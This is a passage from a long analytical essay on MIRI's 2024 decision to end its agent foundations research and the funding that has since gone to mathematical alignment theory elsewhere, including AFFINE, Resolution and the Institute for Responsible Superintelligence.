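Research was still one of MIRI's three objectives. Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding its research team, so a donor who read the update in January would have had little reason to expect the mathematicians to be gone by July. But MIRI may already have been discussing the mathematicians' future. Abram Demski recalled in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision about the team, and then the search for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024.

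### June 2024: the team leaves

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* began with its plans to convince policymakers and the public of an urgent need to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. Two items later, it announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave MIRI at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes" and turned to other priorities.

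MIRI's senior leaders considered keeping the team by changing its focus or by making it an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, as they had done with AI Impacts. MIRI would have lent the group its charitable status and managed its accounts, and the group could have spent only money given for its work. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense", and the newsletter gave no further reason. Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

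MIRI may have made this decision because the theory was wrong, because it was developing too slowly, because MIRI's leaders had lost hope in it, or because advocacy looked like a better use of MIRI's effort. These explanations are easy to confuse, but donors should care which is right, because a theory that was only too slow might still deserve money from someone who expects powerful AI to take longer, while nobody should keep funding a wrong one.

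### Was the theory wrong?

MIRI's leaders don't seem to have said so. They called some of the team's work "stellar" when the team left. Soares did raise the possibility of flaws in a theory, but he was writing about the 2017 programme.

Sabien, a MIRI employee, later gave a similar personal view that agent foundations was a "slam dunk" for its time, but that the research push of 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing. That push may not be the 2017 programme, which Soares had given up on by December 2020. If Sabien is right, MIRI's most successful research was work that its leaders stopped treating as their main focus in 2017.

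But Sabien was judging the research by its quality and influence, not by its progress towards safe AI. Giving MIRI's own view of that progress, Bourgon wrote that people had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI".

The language models were also evidence against the theory's relevance. They came from deep learning, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought in 2016 that MIRI's research was least likely to help if advanced AI was built that way. MIRI's leaders cited GPT-4 as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but they could equally have cited it as a reason to doubt that the theory would fit that AI. The case for funding the theory gets weaker if developers build something it doesn't describe, even though its theorems would still be true.

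When the newsletter came out, one reader asked for a post-mortem on MIRI's agent foundations work, and another asked for one on its 2013 decision to turn to technical research. MIRI doesn't seem to have published either. The idea that the theory was wrong therefore has the least support in MIRI's statements, but outsiders can't rule it out.

### Too slow for the time left

Slow progress is the best-supported explanation, because MIRI gave it repeatedly. Soares gave it in 2020 for the 2017 programme. In about 2022, staff said MIRI's leaders thought some of its research was producing results, but not fast enough to affect whether humanity survived. MIRI gave the same reason for the agent foundations team in June 2024, and that December it wrote that alignment research as a whole, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

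Whether research is too slow depends on how long it needs and how long it has. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a theory has an even chance of being finished within 30 years, and that the chance of finishing in any one year never changes. The chance of finishing within *t* years is then

1 − 2^(−*t*/30).

The chance is 50 per cent with 30 years available, but 19 per cent with nine years, the median in MIRI's poll. It falls by more than half even though nobody has learned anything new about the theory.

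The main belief that changed was probably about how soon smarter-than-human AI would arrive. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI treated it as probably decades away, but by late 2023 most of its researchers expected it in under ten years.

Some readers thought MIRI was giving up too soon. One, responding to the January 2024 update, believed researchers might solve alignment within ten years, because conceptual progress is often invisible until it suddenly arrives. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they believed carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but couldn't give up older notions of space and time, and Einstein took the last step. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions.

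The example is open to the usual objection that it comes from a problem somebody solved. It also supports funding people who think differently from MIRI more than it supports keeping MIRI's own team. But it weakens the case for concluding from MIRI's slow progress that everybody's would be slow. Another reader, who had been arguing with MIRI about strategy since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident about how hard the problem was.

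Slow progress is also hard to tell apart from error when a theory has so few feedback loops. A sound theory 20 years from completion and a mistaken one that will never be finished can both produce interesting theorems every year and nothing an engineer can use. MIRI's leaders may have been right that the work was too slow without knowing whether the theory behind it was sound or mistaken.

### Whose hope mattered

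Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, and when they lost hope, no one else in charge had enough hope to replace theirs. Rob Bensinger, a long-serving member of MIRI's staff, wrote in the discussion under the newsletter that MIRI's leadership did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to want to keep supporting it, though he himself considered its existence "net-positive".

"Net-positive" is a weak endorsement, since it means only that the world is better with the research than without it. But it does show that not everyone at MIRI had come to see the work as worthless or harmful. A funder that agreed entirely with Bensinger could still pay for the team if it had no better use for its money.

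The leaders' pessimism also went well beyond agent foundations, and by 2020 it covered most of the alignment proposals they had seen from anyone. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't "see a way out through hard work alone". Bourgon later acknowledged that such open despair from the founder and the chief executive had been hard on the organisation. By January 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to make people smarter first, perhaps by running human minds on computers, and leave the problem to those smarter people.

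If the leaders thought nearly all alignment research was hopeless, their loss of hope in agent foundations is weak evidence that it was worse than the rest of the field. A donor who shared their view would have had reason to stop funding most alignment research. A more optimistic donor could learn from their decision how two experienced people felt about the deadline, but not how agent foundations compared with other research.

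### Advocacy as a better use of effort

Better prospects for advocacy explain MIRI's new order of priorities in 2023 very well, but they explain the team's departure less well, because MIRI kept funding some alignment research and expected to fund more. MIRI also had money available, as it was about to end the year with $16 million in reserve. A team costing $1 million a year (an invented figure) would have used about 6 per cent of that in its first year. Under fiscal sponsorship, other donors would have covered the cost.

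A small organisation can run short of senior staff's attention as well as money, and managing a mathematics group takes up that attention. A campaign to shut down AI development also creates enemies. One reader of the newsletter felt fairly good about the split because MIRI could be more controversial without damaging the researchers, and the researchers could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics. Another reader had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, but decided after talking to the team's members that they would be better off with their own institution than inside one that had no hope for their work.

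One objection came from within MIRI, in a footnote to the January 2024 update that attributes it to "Lisa". This is Lisa Thiergart, whom the update thanks by her full name and whom MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) introduces as the manager of its research programme. Thiergart agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term. Beyond that, she thought research was MIRI's comparative advantage and should remain a substantial focus.

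Thiergart, who ran MIRI's research, disagreed with its leaders about advocacy, but she also would have changed what the agent foundations team worked on. She wanted more staff doing experiments and more technical work to support regulation, such as finding sound ways to measure whether an AI system meets a safety standard. The team's experience could help produce theoretical frameworks for this work. She also expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI laboratories and building agreement among scientists than from new laws in the next one to three years.

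### What a pause would be for

If MIRI wants the world to stop building more powerful AI, it presumably wants people to use the extra time. A reader of the June newsletter asked why, then, MIRI wouldn't even act as fiscal sponsor for research on problems that somebody will eventually have to solve. The reader knew that MIRI's leaders hoped smarter people would take over the problem, but pointed out that those people would want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

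Bensinger replied that MIRI was open to alignment research and other projects, whether or not their promise depended on a halt. He said it wasn't hopeful enough about this line of research. That position is consistent, but it explains the decision entirely by the loss of hope, and the stated reason for that loss was a shortage of time, which a pause would relieve.

Another commenter wrote that the aim should be to maximise the product of two things:

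length of the delay × rate of progress on alignment.

A year's delay in AI development achieves little if nobody makes progress on alignment during it. On this view, MIRI was working to lengthen the delay while giving up a small part of that progress.

How much this matters depends on the length of the pause. If it took two years to put a similar team back together, that would use up 40 per cent of a five-year pause but only 4 per cent of a 50-year one. MIRI was hoping for a halt that lasted "a very long time", in which there would be time to rebuild almost any research group. But MIRI also thought success was very unlikely. Governments might manage only a short or fragile pause, and a team that already knew the subject would be most useful then.

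The critics' argument is a stronger objection to letting the knowledge scatter than to the team leaving MIRI, because if the researchers could find money elsewhere, they would still be available when a pause came.

### Who stopped first

Donors kept giving to MIRI after the failure of 2020. In the same post where it admitted the failure, MIRI announced $563,000 from SFF to support its research. In the two years after the admission, MIRI received more than in the previous four, largely because of the cryptocurrency gifts of May 2021.

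MIRI told donors in 2020 that it would wait to make its case to them until its plans were more solid. It didn't run another public fundraiser for five years, and contributions dropped to $1.8 million for 2023 and 2024 together. MIRI had largely stopped asking for money, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that donors had withdrawn their support.

Open Philanthropy's position is less clear. It doesn't seem to have made another general-support grant to MIRI since its two-year grant in 2020. One critic of the foundation later claimed that MIRI could no longer get money from it because the foundation was cautious about its own reputation. Even if that is true, it doesn't show what the foundation thought of the mathematics.

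Some individual donors had openly held back donations in 2018 and 2019, but their stated complaints were mostly about secrecy and how hard it was to compare MIRI with other charities. No major funder appears to have announced that it was ending its support because it no longer believed in agent foundations. MIRI gave up on the work while it still had the money to continue.

### The money for the new strategy

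In December 2024 MIRI thought its new strategy might be easier to fund than its research had been, because the case for it was simpler and less technical. It tested this a year later with a fundraiser that aimed for $6 million. MIRI reported raising $3.4 million, made up of $1.8 million in direct donations and $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. This was the largest total of any MIRI fundraiser to that point, but only about 350 people gave, about as many as in 2017 and 2018.

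More than half of them were new. The table shows MIRI's figures for the direct donations, with totals and averages worked out from its percentages.

| Donors | Number | Share of direct donations | Total | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had given to MIRI before | 155 | 62% | about $1.12 million | about $7,200 |
| New to MIRI | 195 | 38% | about $0.68 million | about $3,500 |

Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. With the fundraiser, these gifts total about $16.3 million, more than three times what MIRI spent in its four main years of agent foundations research. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled.

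We cannot infer from these gifts that donors preferred advocacy to mathematics, because nobody offered them that choice. The returning donors may have doubted the mathematics all along, or admired it but decided that stopping the race was now more urgent, or trusted Yudkowsky and Soares to know what to do next. We can infer even less from the new donors' gifts, since they may never have considered funding mathematical research. Although 155 former supporters gave again, most past donors did not. After six years without an appeal, many could have lost touch with MIRI, found other causes or lost money when cryptocurrency prices fell.

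After dropping the research, MIRI still raised large sums, some from the same sources. SFF supported MIRI's research in 2020 and matched donations for its policy work in 2025. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were the main funders behind Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant. These funders, at least, did not require a commitment to mathematical theory.

Restricted funding would have been a better test of what donors thought of the mathematics. If MIRI had kept the team under fiscal sponsorship, supporters could have given to agent foundations, advocacy or both, and the donations would have shown how many wanted to pay for the theory itself.

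## Whether the case for mathematical theory outlasts MIRI's programme

MIRI's leaders lost hope that their mathematicians would finish in time, but other people still fund mathematical theories of alignment. One grant in 2026 was more than two and a half times the total MIRI received from 2013 to 2024. Most of that money, though, is for theory about training and checking real AI systems. Researchers still working on agent foundations mostly rely on much smaller sums.

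The reasons people now give for theory show which of MIRI's six premises they still accept and which they have replaced. New funding doesn't prove the original rationale was right, since funders can repeat a mistake.

### What became of the team

Abram Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month when he wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research. He asked readers to fund it through Patreon subscriptions because he preferred that to continually justifying himself in grant applications. He wanted to find conditions under which an AI system that can rewrite itself would choose to keep its safety-relevant properties. He also hoped to use the same mathematics to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

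Demski's most expensive Patreon subscription was $50 a month at first. At that price he would have needed 200 subscribers to earn $120,000 a year, which is a lot for a subject so few people follow. Readers urged him to add more expensive options, and someone soon took one at $500. He didn't expect Patreon to become his main source of income.

Larger grants kept more of the work going. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes five recipients with clear ties to agent foundations:

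| Recipient | Amount recommended | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Sam Eisenstat worked on agent foundations at MIRI |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Extended logical induction at MIRI's 2019 fellows programme |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | $244,000, in two grants | Trains new researchers |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Found a simpler relative of Löb's theorem |
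| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 | Vanessa Kosoy's research group |

These come to about $1.44 million, or 4 per cent of the round. MIRI spent an average of about $1.3 million a year on everything it did from 2013 to 2016, the central years of its agent foundations research. So, ignoring inflation, one funder supported this kind of research in a single round on about the scale that MIRI once did. SFF recommended slightly more, $1.6 million, for MIRI itself, which by then was campaigning for a halt.

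Half of the Eisenstat grant went through MIRI. MIRI's leaders had decided in 2024 against sponsoring the whole team in this way, but they seem to have been willing to do so for one programme.

The grants are weaker evidence of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's confidence than they look. The fund designed its system to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator, even if the others are indifferent. Evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar to each applicant would do, and Jaan Tallinn, who provides the money, decides how far to defer to each evaluator. Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI were evaluators in the 2025 round. The published figures are totals for groups of evaluators, so they don't show whether Soares or Bourgon wanted to fund the research that MIRI had dropped.

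### AFFINE and the problem of legible work

AFFINE tries to bring newcomers into this research. In spring 2026, about 30 people attended its first seminar, held for a month at a chateau in the Czech countryside. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors. According to AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), the seminar would cost $179,520, and a budget of up to $1,616,120 would also pay for about ten participants to continue for another 11 months. A private funder covered the seminar.

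The organisers estimated that the seminar alone, at about $180,000, would achieve 44 per cent of the project's full value, and a minimal fellowship, at $240,000, would achieve 70 per cent. On these figures, each dollar between $180,000 and $240,000 adds about 20 times as much value as each further dollar up to the full programme. One organiser later thought the estimates overstated what the group could do on a very tight budget. Even if they are only roughly right, a small donor could make far more difference to this project than to a large laboratory.

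AFFINE's organisers openly said they thought it very likely that none of the fellows would produce a clearly promising result. They hoped instead that the seminar would produce people who understood the problem, could explain it to governments and could start good organisations when money became abundant. This is the old argument for funding MIRI as a source of talent, and it is just as hard to test. Participants later gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, but they could have enjoyed a month of mathematics and conversation without getting better at research.

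Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had spent about seven years on alignment at MIRI, gave the fullest support. Despite guessing that the problem was too hard for humans to solve any time soon, Benson-Tilsen recommended the programme to anyone who wanted to fund alignment research, because it was new and trying something different was worth more than usual when the field had made little headway. Richard Ngo also liked the idea, but thought the plan to choose participants who fitted in well and wanted to save the world might exclude some of the best scientists.

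Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, had a more basic objection. He said students tended to escape from the real problem by studying linear algebra or reading other people's papers, because those tasks are hard but have an obvious next step. He thought the proposal didn't explain how to teach someone to keep thinking when no next step is obvious. The organisers replied that they knew this was difficult and would try to teach the skill, though they didn't expect most people to acquire it.

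AFFINE's organisers blame the shortage of such thinkers partly on funders. In their view, money and status go to work whose value outsiders can easily see. Most training programmes expect results within months, and in an unsettled field the only reliable way to produce them is to adopt somebody else's framing of the problem before knowing whether it is right. The organisers found that even their own participants took time to believe that nobody would judge them on output.

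The complaint is fair, because MIRI's most important step towards logical induction was noticing a question, which would not have looked like progress in a report. The complaint also applies directly to Coefficient Giving, which now asks the people it funds for "legible outputs". But a funder who stops asking for them has to give on trust, with no way to tell slow, deep thinking from thinking that won't produce anything. AFFINE's modest budget is a sensible answer, because a funder who can't judge the result can at least limit how much money a mistake would waste.

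### Resolution and the largest grant

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that began the month before and focuses on alignment theory. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is about 11 times the total of the foundation's four general-support grants to MIRI.

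Resolution is a new organisation that brings together researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, and from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it, and it aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to work in five research areas, and agent foundations is part of one of them. The UK AISI alignment team also ran the Alignment Project, which, like Safeguarded AI, is another current source of money for theory. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, according to UK AISI.

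Its argument for theory starts from a limitation of testing that also troubled MIRI. Developers can observe how a system behaves in training and evaluations, but they also need to know how it will behave on long, large-scale tasks in the world, where they have much less control. Resolution thinks AI companies' methods can work without giving any principled idea of when they will fail.

Resolution wants, among other things, an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level if developers make quantities such as training time and data large enough. An example would be a theorem about debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge assess their answers. Resolution hopes to prove such a guarantee under simplifying assumptions and then move real training as close to those assumptions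 as possible. It doesn't expect to prove one for neural networks.

This has the same weakness as logical induction. A guarantee about what happens with enough training doesn't show how much is enough, and it may not hold at all if the assumptions are only nearly true. But Resolution's theory has a better chance of being useful, because it is about methods that developers could use on neural networks. If a theorem implies that more training will make a certain kind of error rarer, researchers can test that by training a model.

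Researchers can also use theory to catch errors that experiments miss, and vice versa. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems generate 100 research ideas, of which five are sound. An experiment passes 90 per cent of the sound ideas and 20 per cent of the rest, so about 19 per cent of the ideas that pass are sound. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 52 per cent of the ideas that pass both are sound. The improvement disappears if both checks depend on the same bad definition of safety, because they will then pass the same unsound ideas.

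Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The additional money therefore depends on whether Resolution can use it, not on whether its research is working. Coefficient Giving is also Resolution's only initial funder, although it once preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's budget. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

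Six weeks is a short time to assess a theoretical programme that nobody has yet carried out, so the founders' track records must have mattered a lot. Irving helped develop the use of human feedback to train language models, now a standard alignment method, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics. MIRI's researchers had no comparable track records in 2016. The grant is therefore good evidence that a large funder now accepts the need for theory, but weaker evidence that it would fund MIRI's kind of theory or institute.

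### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) makes a case much closer to MIRI's original one. It was founded in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2026 by three researchers: Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a leading cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute.

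They want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secrecy. In Goldwasser's best-known work, for example, she, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff asked in 1985 how someone could prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To answer, they had to define what it means to learn nothing from a conversation, a step MIRI would have called deconfusion. By their definition, you learn nothing if you could have written a convincing transcript of the conversation by yourself. They could then design a "zero-knowledge" proof and show that it met the definition.

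The two institutes' arguments match quite closely:

| MIRI's premise | RESI's counterpart |
|---|---|
| The first failure may be impossible to undo | Testing can find failures but can't show that an important kind is absent, and safety is hard to add after people come to depend on a system |
| Nobody can say what a safe agent would be | Vague safety goals need precise definitions |
| Mathematics about idealised cases is the way to find out | Definitions and working mechanisms develop together, along with proofs that some goals are impossible |
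| The results will apply to real systems | Researchers will try promising designs in real systems |
| The results will arrive in time | AI will speed up the research, and partial results can help along the way |
| A small group outside academia can find them | Researchers from several fields will work together and share ideas early |

RESI's version needs weaker assumptions. A flaw that takes ten years to remove from hospitals and banks is reason enough to design carefully, even if there is no sudden catastrophe. RESI's version also guards better against pursuing the wrong idealisation, since an engineer who tries a design may discover what the theorists left out. If RESI shares its ideas early, outsiders can criticise them, which MIRI's policy of secrecy made difficult.

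The founders' academic standing has less bearing on whether the argument is sound, though it may matter more to funders. Daniel Dewey had counted it against MIRI that so few AI researchers advocated for its work. A Turing Award winner can attract colleagues and get a hearing from AI companies, but an award for cryptography doesn't show that AI safety is enough like cryptography for the same approach to work.

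The comparison with cryptography may not hold. A cryptographer can usually describe what an attacker wants, such as to read a message, and what the attacker is allowed to do. Someone defining a safe superintelligence has to rule out harms that nobody has thought of yet. Most cryptographic proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and nobody knows what the equivalent assumption about an AI system would be.

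RESI's plan to study how guarantees combine is promising because it addresses a problem AI developers already have. Suppose one AI agent can read a company's private files but can't use the internet, and another can use the internet but can't read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can if they can message each other. A theory of which guarantees still hold when people connect systems would be useful long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

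RESI's founders give two reasons to think their approach could be fast enough. Parts of cryptography developed quickly once the right people agreed on the right questions, and researchers now have AI to help them invent ideas, attack definitions and check proofs. The founders' answer also begins "It has to be", which explains the need for speed but gives no grounds for expecting success.

### What cheaper proofs change

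AI can now do a lot of mathematics that only people could do when MIRI had its agent foundations team. Resolution cites AI's disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

AI help with writing and checking proofs does most to support MIRI's premise that the results would arrive in time. With it, a small team can attempt more proofs and depends less on finding the few people who can follow a difficult argument. An AI system could probably have found the gaps in MIRI's proof about unbounded delays before MIRI sent out the paper.

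But proving theorems rarely held MIRI up. That proof took less than a week, so a machine that produced it instantly would have saved little time. Nobody could have asked a team of AI agents to prove naturalized induction in 2014, because the problem was to find a definition worth proving anything about. The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, had been a precise statement since 1946.

How much time AI would save depends on how much of the work is proof. In the earlier invented example, a theory has an even chance of being finished within 30 years. With three years left before superintelligence, the chance of finishing it is 7 per cent. If half of the 30 years would go on proofs and half on finding the right definitions, reducing the time for proofs to nothing would raise that chance to only 13 per cent. For the chance to reach 50 per cent, AI would have to speed up all the work tenfold,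 including the search for definitions.

AI can help with definitions indirectly. Researchers often discover that a definition is wrong by working out what it implies, as with the program that chooses $5 over $10. If AI can find such consequences in an hour, researchers can discard bad definitions much faster. They still have to propose good candidates and notice when a definition with no obvious flaws fails to capture the intended concept.

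### Whether AI can judge what is worth proving

Resolution, whose plans depend on automating as much research as possible, says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. People learn this judgement through long experience and close mentoring. Resolution's founders expect machines to acquire it eventually, but think the best researchers still have more of it.

For now, Resolution plans to keep people closely involved. The AI successes on Erdős's problems came from systems that ran unaided on many well-defined questions. Resolution expects its own automation to be more like ordinary programming with AI, in which people and machines take turns and gradually build something large. It also wants to collect data on how experts choose research directions, so that models can learn from them.

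Its founders are not confident that this will work in time. Language models make mistakes, and some will be very hard to catch in work that depends on judgement. A computer can check a proof and reward a model for getting it right, but nobody has an equally reliable way to assess a choice of research direction. Models' skill at proof could therefore improve much faster than their judgement.

Weak judgement could do even more harm once proofs are easy to produce. An organisation that can produce 1,000 correct theorems a month will need someone to decide which ones matter, and funders will learn much less from a single hard theorem than they used to. AFFINE's organisers conclude that skill at finding the right questions will decide how much useful research gets done. That favours funding a few people with unusually good judgement, though funders have never found it easy to identify them.

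### The case that theory is now a worse buy

Someone who expects superintelligence within about three years could accept everything above and still refuse to fund theory. AI tools make theoretical research faster, but they also help people write code and run experiments. If both kinds of research become ten times as productive, theory is no more attractive relative to experiments than it was before. Experiments also tend to give an answer sooner, which matters more when little time is left.

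In the earlier invented example of expected value, if AI came soon through deep learning, the theory was worth 1 unit and machine-learning safety research was worth 20. Making the theory ten times as likely to succeed in time would raise its value to only 10 units, half that of the safety research, even if the latter's value didn't also rise.

That theory has a 5 per cent chance of being relevant, so to match the alternative, its chance of succeeding in time would have to be 40 per cent instead of 2 per cent. A theory with a 50 per cent chance of being relevant would need only a 4 per cent chance of succeeding in time. For a funder with short timelines, choosing theory about the systems that developers are training therefore matters at least as much as speeding up the mathematics. This is a good reason to prefer Resolution's research to MIRI's old agenda, and Open Philanthropy's advisers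 made much the same point in 2016.

Once a theory is finished, AI developers also have to use it. Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train their most advanced systems, and calls the challenges of doing so within two or three years "immense". It also expects to compete with other alignment groups for a small number of experienced researchers. If a theorist could run useful safety tests instead, funding their theoretical work means forgoing those tests.

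Small grants for agent foundations are easier to defend against this argument than large ones. A few million dollars a year would keep the research going, which makes sense as a hedge in case powerful AI takes longer than expected or governments delay it. Spending $160 million can be justified only if theory can help soon.

Theory might do that without producing a safe design. Resolution's founders say they will look for obstacles as well as solutions, and chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because "We might need to yell". A proof that a popular safety method cannot work under realistic conditions would be useful within three years, and might take much less time to find than a method that works. MIRI could use it immediately in its campaign for a halt.
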